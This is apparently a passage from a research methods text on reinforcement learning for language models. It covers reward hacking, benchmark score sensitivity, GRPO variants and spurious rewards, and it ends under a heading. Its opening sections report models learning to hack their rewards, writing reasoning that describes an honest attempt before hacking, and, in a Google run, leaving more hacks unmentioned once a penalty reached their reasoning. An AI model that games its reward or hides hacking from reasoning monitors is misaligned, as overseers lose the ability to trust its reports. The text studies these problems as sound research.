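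Golechha and colleagues then repeated the procedure, but a configuration error left in a prompt from earlier tests that described the tricks and told the model not to use them. With that prompt, all four models learned to hack, including both GPT-OSS models. A reader who knew only the model, the problems and the training algorithm could not have predicted the outcome.

The length of training also mattered. In one run, Olmo 32B learned to hack and later stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to almost nothing before the model learned to hack again, more reliably than before. A researcher who ended one of these runs during the collapse would have reported that the model didn't hack.

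A KL penalty, which discourages large changes from the starting model during training, may also affect what models write about their hacks. Golechha and colleagues compared two Olmo 7B runs that differed only in this penalty. Both hacked at similar rates, but the model trained with the penalty more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt and then hacked. Golechha and colleagues don't treat this difference as established, because they had not repeated the comparison with more seeds.

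### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also affected this reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

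Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the answers that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

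Hacking probably increased, but a search of the reasoning for suspicious words would have suggested that it had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A careful reader of the reasoning could still have caught most hacks, but the share it didn't mention grew.

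Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer affected the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the idea that the penalty caused the drop. The size of the effect is less certain, because rounding differences alone greatly changed how often the model admitted its failures in the Countdown runs by Feng and colleagues. Another run at Google might therefore give different figures. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

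### What one run can establish

If a single run shows reward hacking, confirmed by reading the answers, then the reward has a flaw that this model can learn to exploit under these settings. That is enough reason to fix the reward, but one run can't establish how often hacking happens or what causes it, because the same setup might not produce hacking with another seed.

Seeing no hacking in a run is weaker evidence than seeing it, because the model may never have tried the exploit, training may have stopped too soon, or the monitor may have checked the wrong file. If hacking appears in one run out of three, three runs will all look clean about 30% of the time, and it takes eight runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it once.

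If a trained model doesn't hack, asking it to hack helps to interpret that result. A model that can't find the exploit even when asked, as happened with many of EleutherAI's problems, may behave well only because it lacks the ability, and a stronger model could behave differently. The result is better evidence of the model's tendencies if it can hack on request but otherwise doesn't.

Tests of safeguards need several seeds for the same reason. When Qwen3-4B trains on coding problems whose tests it can overwrite, the same safeguard can prevent hacking with one seed and fail with another. Most runs end with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40% to 60%. An average of 15% over three runs could mean that two runs had no hacking and one had a rate of 45%. Researchers should report each run separately, along with the true score, since a safeguard can also suppress hacking by stopping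 the model from learning anything.

To show that a change starts or stops hacking, researchers need several runs with the change and several without it, with everything else kept the same. Suppose hacking appears in all three runs with the change and in none of the three without it. If the change had no effect and three of the six runs were going to hack anyway, there would be a 10% chance that those three were all in the same group. With four runs in each group and hacking in four of the eight, the chance falls to about 3%.

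## Checking reported gains in language models

In the Countdown experiments, a trained model's hacking rate depended on how the tester sampled its answers. Benchmark scores depend on similar choices. When a paper reports that RLVR raised a model's score by five points, readers need to know how the researchers tested the model before and after RLVR, because changing the test settings can move a score by more than that.

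### From a question to a score

Researchers often test RLVR models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American high school mathematics competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The testing program takes each question through four steps:

1. **Prompt.** It adds any instructions, such as a request to put the final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box. It may also add the chat template, the fixed markers that surrounded users' messages when developers trained the model to chat.
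2. **Sampling.** The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one.
3. **Token limit.** The program stops the model if the answer gets too long.
4. **Extraction.** An answer extractor finds the final answer in the text, and the program compares it with the correct one.

Two settings control the sampling, temperature and top-p. A temperature of T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0, the program always takes the more likely token. Top-p removes the least likely tokens. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and a top-p of 0.9, the program keeps the first three tokens, because the first two add up to only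 0.8.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with one attempt at each. Averaging many attempts per problem estimates the same quantity with less noise. Pass@k instead counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 30% but a pass@8 of 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a recurring pattern in which papers allow the trained model more attempts than its base model, so part of the reported gain comes from the extra attempts.

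### How far the settings move a score

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, listed the test settings behind 21 published models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and attempts per problem from 1 to 64. They then tested nine models themselves on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics benchmarks, changing one thing at a time:

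| What changed | Largest effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Evaluation seed | up to 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | up to 8 points |
| Evaluation framework | 4.5 points |

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. But AIME 2024 has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, and if a model's answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The larger figures are therefore probably the whole range between runs. In their main results, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 is mostly between 2 and 9 points, which is still large.

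Higher temperatures raised the models' best scores but made them less stable. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model. This avoids favoring whichever model suits a shared setting, but it brings back the problem of picking the best of several noisy scores. With 11 temperatures, ten runs at each, and a standard deviation of 4.8 points between single runs, the best average would be about 2.4 points too high even if temperature made no difference. The tester should therefore choose the temperature using different questions from those used for the reported score.

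The hardware test used the same models and settings on five clusters with different graphics processors. The averages for one small model differed by up to 8 points. If each average covered ten runs, chance alone would typically separate the best and worst of five clusters by about 4 points, so part of this gap may be noise. Anyone comparing two models can avoid hardware differences by testing both on the same machine.

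Evaluation frameworks are ready-made testing programs, each with its own prompts and answer extractor. One model scored 26.6% in both of the frameworks that Hochlehnert and colleagues compared. Another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Each score came from three runs of 30 questions, so the gap is only four right answers out of 90.

Models tuned to follow instructions did worse without their chat template, while a base model such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template. Giving two models the same prompt can therefore be unfair, much as giving TRPO and PPO the same large network was unfair to PPO.

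### Ten tests on the same 30 questions

Hochlehnert and colleagues next retested published models in one standard setup, using ten evaluation seeds for each. Nine of these models were trained with reinforcement learning from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger R1. The table shows the average scores of R1-Distill-1.5B and three of the nine, with the standard deviation between runs.

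| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (base model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

To judge a gain, the reader needs the standard error of the difference between two averages. For Open-RS1 on AIME 2024, this is

√(4.8²/10 + 6.0²/10) = 2.4 points

The difference is 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 5 points. These tests therefore show no gain, but they don't rule out a small gain or loss.

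DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points has a standard error of 2.6, so it is 3.2 standard errors above zero, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 14 points. The gain is very unlikely to be due to sampling luck.

The "±" figures describe the spread of single runs, but they are easy to misread as margins of error for the averages. An average of ten runs varies about a third as much as a single run, so the overlap between 28.7 ± 4.8 and 37.0 ± 6.6 doesn't show that the difference is insignificant. Hochlehnert and colleagues encourage the same misreading in their opening figure, which shows the improved scores within the spread of the base model's single runs. They conclude from this that the methods don't significantly outperform the base model. DeepScaleR's average does lie within that spread, but their detailed results count its improvement as significant.

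They also dismiss FastCuRL's gain because it did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. By the same calculation, FastCuRL was 3.7 standard errors ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2.3 ahead on AIME 2025. The 2025 lead would be significant at the 5% level on its own, but not after correcting for the nine models tested, so the result is borderline rather than negative.

The ten seeds leave out two kinds of uncertainty, one of which comes from the choice of questions. If the base model had the same 28.7% chance on every question, the standard deviation of single runs would be √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.3 points. The measured 4.8 is lower because the model nearly always solves some questions and nearly never solves others. The remaining variation, √(8.3² − 4.8²) = 6.8 points, comes from which 30 questions are in the test. Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 to 1.5 but does not reduce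 the 6.8. Much of this variation between question sets cancels when two models answer the same questions, though not if training helped only with certain kinds of question. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.0 points on AIME 2025, which has 30 different questions, is therefore valuable evidence.

The ten seeds also leave out the variation between training runs, because all ten tests of DeepScaleR used the same finished model.

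Some gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. A method called LIMR raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 it scored 7.8%, below the base model's 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting. This explanation fits LIMR better than DeepScaleR, because DeepScaleR's score fell between the two years by about as much as its base model's did.

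Questions from older benchmarks may also have been in the base model's training data. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem, it still reached the right answer 58% of the time on MATH-500, an older benchmark, but never on AIME 2025.

Reinforcement learning clearly helped some base models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 64.6% to 77.9% with one published method and to 83.9% with another. Its developers' instruction-tuned version scored 77.1%, so only the second method clearly beat a model that anyone could already download.

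### Low baselines and high published scores

A reported gain is too large if the paper overstates the trained model's score or understates the base model's. Two groups have retested several of the same trained models on AIME 2024:

| Model | Published | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
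| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | not tested |

A lucky evaluation seed can hardly explain the published score of 46.7% for Open-RS3, so something else about the test presumably differed. The model's single runs had a standard deviation of 4.6 points in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which would put the published score almost four standard deviations above its average. The retest confirmed DAPO's score, and on another benchmark, AMC 2023, two models scored 4.6 and 6.4 points higher in the retest than in their developers' reports. Tu and colleagues treat the gaps as evidence that scores are sensitive to the setup, partly because some of the published figures were based on different measures.

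In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base model scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models with official or standardized scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported base model scores well below these figures. In several cases, even the trained model scored lower than its base model had in the official or standardized evaluation.

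One of the seven papers, known for training models on random rewards, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training and gained 28.8 points from training with correct rewards, reaching about 78%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same base model, and two other research groups reported about the same score. From that baseline, the gain is about 14 points, about half the published one.

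That calculation assumes that a better test would not also have raised the trained model's score. If it had added 15 points to both models' scores, the published gain would be correct. The essay's authors can't exclude this because they compared published numbers and did not rerun the models. Their essay is therefore better read as a claim that the papers' evidence is insufficient than as a claim that the methods don't work. Some of the official scores also came from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models got none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't fully fair, but argue that a method credited with better reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few worked examples do.

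### Where the extractor looks

Finding out whether better scoring would help both models equally requires scoring the same outputs in two ways. Lyu (2026) did this in *Same Answer, New Box* for gains outside mathematics, which researchers often take as a sign that reasoning learned from mathematics carries over to other subjects.

Lyu asked models questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. On one question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the answer was B. A version that the SimpleRL-Zoo project trained on mathematics also chose B, but wrote it inside \boxed{}. A scoring program that reads only the contents of \boxed{} marks the first answer wrong and the second right.

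Lyu therefore scored all the outputs again with a new extractor that accepts an answer either in the box or clearly stated in the text. Over 500 questions, the calculation is:

- Gain according to the box-only extractor: 30.6 points
- Gain according to Lyu's extractor: 9.8 points
- Format gain: 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points
- Format gain as a share of the reported gain: 20.8/30.6 = 68%

About two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore came from where the model wrote its answers. Lyu repeated the comparison for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter base and trained models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The tests used two prompts and several extractors copied from public code. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain (95% interval 77% to 87%).

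The explanation seems solid. Among outputs with a readable answer, 27% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58% of those from the trained models. On two sets of mathematics problems, where both kinds of model already boxed nearly every answer, the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. To check the new extractor, language models also read a sample of the outputs without being told which model had written each one. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%.

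Other extractors gave very different results on the same ARC-Challenge outputs:

| Extractor | What it reads | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's | a box or a stated answer | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | a box, then any letter in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu acknowledges that even 9.8 is too high here, because the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found correct answers from the base model that Lyu's extractor missed. The simple-evals result is too low, because neither prompt specified an "Answer:" line and the trained model put its answers in boxes.

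In the one larger pair with a gain to analyze, Qwen2.5-32B and the version trained with the DAPO method, format accounted for 2.1% of the gain (interval −18.5% to 19.9%), rather than 82%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked it to, and the trained model rarely used a box when the prompt didn't. Because this is a single pair, the difference could come from the model's size, the training method or the base model.

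The 82% figure also doesn't estimate how much published gains are inflated, because Lyu wrote the prompts and paired some extractors with benchmarks that the extractors' developers don't use them for. SimpleRL-Zoo's developers tested their models with a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code, which also reads letters in the text. For that extractor, the format share in Lyu's comparisons was 56%.

A format gain can be useful, because a program that reads the answers will work better if the trained model more reliably puts them in a box when the prompt asks for it. But that is an improvement in following instructions, and it doesn't show that skill in mathematics has carried over to science questions.

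### Answers that run out of room

An extractor can't find an answer that the model never reached. Models trained to reason at length may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and most tests give an unfinished attempt a score of zero. The score is therefore

pass@1 = share of attempts finished × share of finished attempts that are right

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts within the token limit and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. After training, it finishes 90% and still gets 80% of those right, so it scores 72%. The 24-point gain comes entirely from finishing more attempts, and a higher token limit might have given the base model much of it without training.

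Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured this on physics and mathematics problems for 20 published models and the reasoning models they started from. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores, counting both gains and losses. (The match with Lyu's figure is a coincidence.) On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% on the same problems.

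A tight token limit can also hide what a model has learned. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B writes longer answers than its base model, so with a limit of about 2,000 tokens it finished 65% of its attempts, compared with 98% for the base model.

Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with a length limit high enough for the base model to finish at least 93% of its physics answers. Tested at that limit, all sixteen got a higher share of their finished answers right than their base models did, which raised their physics scores by about 3 points on average. So training did more than teach the models to be brief. But they rarely solved problems that the base model had failed in all eight of its attempts. By Yang's measure, such problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets, and the base model might have solved some of them with more attempts.

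The first factor in the formula, accuracy on finished attempts, can fall even if a model has become no worse at any problem, because a model that finishes more often also finishes harder problems. Yang therefore also compared accuracy on only the problems both models finished, and there too the trained model was ahead in all sixteen cases.

Models can also raise their scores by attempting questions they used to leave unanswered. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no answer 1,136 times, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning did so 103 times. On the questions that both attempted, the first was right 12.5% of the time and the second 10.0%. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, extra guesses can raise a model's total score even if it is no more accurate.

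### The software around an agent

When a language model acts over many steps, the result also depends on its harness, the software that passes it observations and controls what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games with no instructions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

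*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes the two ways the foundation runs models. In the Standard harness, all models have the same simple interface and carry forward only the notes they write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra with newer results from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

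| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points with the Standard harness and by 2.5 points with the adapter. Faisal also reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the Standard harness, so the first model to reach 100% does not lead when all models use the same interface.

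OpenAI had challenged the Standard harness in July 2026, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

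ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both scores because they measure different things. The adapter score is the better guide for someone who will use the model with its provider's own software. The Standard score compares models under equal conditions, but those conditions can suit some models better than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more in the Standard harness than one that takes good notes.

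The real mistake is comparing scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for promoting GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% gives an improvement of 92 percentage points. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement was 55 points, which is still very large.

The harness can also change how much other settings affect the score. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much reasoning the model does before it acts. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

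### How to recheck a gain

A reader can do the first of these checks on an ordinary computer if the researchers have published the models' outputs. The later checks require running the models again.

1. Score the stored outputs with a second extractor. For each model, report how often each extractor finds an answer at all, and read some of the outputs on which the two disagree. Lyu points out that the rate for the base model is available before any training starts, so researchers can fix a poor extractor early.
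2. Count the unfinished and blank answers for each model. If the base model has many more of them, compare accuracy on the questions that both models answered.
3. Look up the base model's score in its developers' report and in an independent test. If the paper's figure is much lower, find out why before trusting the gain.
4. Test both models again on the same machine, with the same framework and the same number of attempts. Set the token limit at or above the one used in training, as Yang recommends, and check that the base model usually finishes.
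5. Choose the prompt and temperature for each model on separate questions, with the same amount of search for both.
6. Run at least ten evaluation seeds on a benchmark as small as AIME. Report the difference between the averages with its standard error, and publish the result for every question so that others can see whether a few questions produced the whole gain.
7. Repeat the comparison on questions written after the developers collected the models' training data.
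8. If the paper claims that the training method works, and not only that one finished model is better, train again with new seeds.

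## Checking the training recipe of a language model

A careful retest can show that a trained model beats its base model, but not which part of the training caused the improvement. Papers on RLVR usually attribute it to a recipe, which consists of an update formula and its settings, training questions and rewards. Many recent recipes are variants of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024.

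### How GRPO weights an answer

PPO uses a second network to estimate how good an action was. For a large language model, that network is expensive to train, so GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current model, for example eight.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
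4. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage, and every token in the answer gets the same one.
5. Update the model with PPO's clipped objective, averaging over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the division in step 4 and the averaging in step 5 each introduce a bias.

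Suppose one of eight answers is right. The mean is 0.125, so the right answer has a weight of 0.875 after step 3. The standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331, and dividing by it raises the weight to 2.65. If four of the eight are right, the division only raises the weight of each right answer from 0.5 to 1.

| Right answers out of 8 | Weight of a right answer, before and after dividing | Weight of a wrong answer, before and after | Total size of all eight weights, before and after |
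|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 → 2.65 | −0.125 → −0.38 | 1.75 → 5.29 |
| 4 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 → −1 | 4 → 8 |
| 7 | 0.125 → 0.38 | −0.875 → −2.65 | 1.75 → 5.29 |

Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because it favors questions that the model almost never or almost always solves. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), leaves out the division. But the last column shows that a question with four right answers has the most total weight with or without the division, which only narrows the gap. As *DisCO* (2025) points out, Dr. GRPO still weights a question with solve rate p in proportion to p(1 − p), so it has a difficulty bias too.

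The practical difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO may be small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates training on 6,000 questions with realistic difficulties. Questions with a solve rate below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. The simulation gives each question its own one-number policy, so it leaves out any effect that learning one question has on another.

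### Long wrong answers

The averaging in step 5 gives every answer the same total weight, whatever its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. It also encourages short right answers more per token than long ones.

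Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the token limit. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Answers got longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. The model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO and solved about as many problems.

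These results suggest that some of the growth in answer length comes from the averaging, though not all of it, since Dr. GRPO's answers grew longer too. Researchers had often taken such growth as a sign that a model was learning to reason at length.

Some studies that reported such growth used PPO, whose formula doesn't divide by the length of the answer. Liu and colleagues checked the PPO code in five public projects (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divided by length. A researcher who compared the GRPO and PPO papers would see a difference that these programs didn't have.

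### Five changes to GRPO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, began with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% for reinforcement learning on the same base model, and Yu and colleagues suspected that its paper had left out important details. They added five changes, one on top of another:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
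| + Ignore answers that hit the token limit | 36 | +6 |
| + Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 | +2 |
| + Penalize answers gradually as they near the token limit | 41 | +3 |
| + Give every token in the group equal weight | 42 | +1 |
| + Replace questions that the model always or never solves | 50 | +8 |

The first change resembles the correct handling of time limits in Hopper. By default, the program penalized an answer that was cut off at the length limit, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound.

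The last change deals with groups where all the answers get the same reward. Every advantage is then 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. Such questions become more common as the model improves. DAPO keeps sampling until it has a full batch of questions with both right and wrong answers.

Yu and colleagues report that DAPO passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. But a DAPO step can require generating more answers, because the program throws some away, so the number of steps is a poor measure of the computation used. They say the extra answers hardly changed total training time, because the longest answers take up most of it.

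The gain measured for each change depends on the order in which the changes were added, as with PPO's added code. Equal token weights added one point after three other changes, and might have added more or less on their own. Each score averages 32 attempts per question, which removes much of the sampling noise, but the table doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The gains of 1 and 2 points are therefore weak evidence that those two changes help, while the full 20-point gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

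DAPO and Dr. GRPO both claim to repair GRPO, but they disagree about the division:

| Algorithm | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Averages the loss over |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | each answer's tokens, then the answers |
| Dr. GRPO | no | a fixed constant |
| DAPO | yes | all the tokens in the group |

### Two programs running one model

Most RLVR systems generate answers with a fast program, such as vLLM, and calculate the updates with a separate training program. Both programs hold the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The answers therefore come from a slightly different policy than the training program's, although the update formula assumes the two are the same.

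Small differences can add up over a long answer. Suppose the two programs differ by 0.1% on each of 5,000 tokens. If the differences go up and down at random, the probability of the whole answer will typically be off by about 7%. If they all go the same way, it will be off by a factor of about 148.

Part of the difference comes from the number format. Developers commonly use BF16, which covers a wide range of sizes but keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16 keeps 10, so its rounding steps are 8 times finer, but very large or very small numbers can fall outside its range. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, identified BF16 rounding as the main cause of the mismatch and found that switching to FP16 made training more stable. Developers can also keep BF16 and multiply each token's update by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities,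 up to a cap.

None of this appears in the formula for GRPO. Two teams could follow the same published recipe and get different results because they used different generation programs. A paper should therefore name both programs, their versions and the number format in each.

### Comparing many recipes

*Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tests many of these techniques in a single codebase, on models from the Qwen3 family. Equal token weights helped base models but did little for models already tuned to follow instructions. When training started from a base model, a simple method that used equal token weights and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions did better than both GRPO and DAPO. This division scales every question by the same amount, which avoids the problem that Liu and colleagues describe.

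Most comparisons stop after a fixed amount of training, which can favor a recipe that learns quickly and then stalls. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study whole learning curves. They fitted each one with the formula

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute needed to get halfway there, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

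Suppose two recipes start at 0.30, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and gets halfway there from its starting score after 1 unit of compute. The second has a ceiling of 0.70 and takes 3 units to get halfway. After 1 unit, the first recipe leads by 0.45 to 0.40. After 10 units, the second leads by 0.61 to 0.57, so choosing a recipe for a long run from the results of a short experiment would have led to the wrong choice.

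Khatri and colleagues found that the choices about averaging and normalization mostly affected the speed of learning and had little effect on the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between the two programs, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This gain is well outside the margin of error of about 0.02 suggested by three repeats of one recipe. In this study, the number format affected the ceiling more than several of the choices that distinguish named algorithms.

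### Random rewards that raise scores

All of these recipes are based on the assumption that the model improves because the reward identifies the right answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with worse rewards in place of the correct one. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| An answer earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
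|---|---|
| it is right | 29.1 |
| it matches the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

When Qwen2.5-Math was trained with random rewards, it gained almost three quarters as much as it did with correct ones. But for Llama and OLMo2 models, random and wrong rewards nearly always had little effect or lowered scores. A new reward tested only on Qwen2.5-Math could therefore look successful even if it carried no information.

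Part of the gain reflects the low starting score that Chandak and colleagues questioned. Liu and colleagues measured 50.6% for the untrained model with the same template and 69.0% without any template, which is close to the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached by training with coin-toss rewards.

Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different templates. Its average score over five benchmarks started at about 8% with DeepSeek's R1 template, 24% with Qwen's own and 33% with no template. Given suitable training questions, all three versions ended near 40%, so the same final score could appear as a gain of 32, 16 or 7 points depending on the template.

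The template doesn't explain why random rewards would change the model in a useful direction. Researchers have proposed several reasons.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28% of the time. After training on random rewards, about 95% of its answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this increase would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain.

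Shao and colleagues tested the idea by making models begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points without any training, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by more than 21. They also withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding answers that matched wrong labels still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the only useful habit.

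When rewards are assigned by coin toss, PPO's clipping, which GRPO keeps, may strengthen what the model already tends to write. Random rewards raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it, so the average advantage is zero, but clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops the increase. A token at 90% would reach its limit only at 108%, so clipping never stops its increase.

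When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance depending on the seed. They left the exact mechanism open in the 2025 version of their paper, but proposed clipping bias as the explanation in the 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. They derive a limit on how much clipping can contribute and conclude that it is too little to teach the model anything useful. Clipping makes the model more confident, but they found that more confidence doesn't by itself raise accuracy. They also saw gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, a strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less damage.

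**Memorized test questions.** Tu and colleagues' test with shortened problems suggested that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a similar test in which the model reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced a path inside Qwen2.5 models trained on spurious rewards by which they retrieve memorized answers, starting in layers 18 to 20. The scores on newer questions fit this account. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which can't have been in Qwen's training data, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

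### Random rewards on new problems

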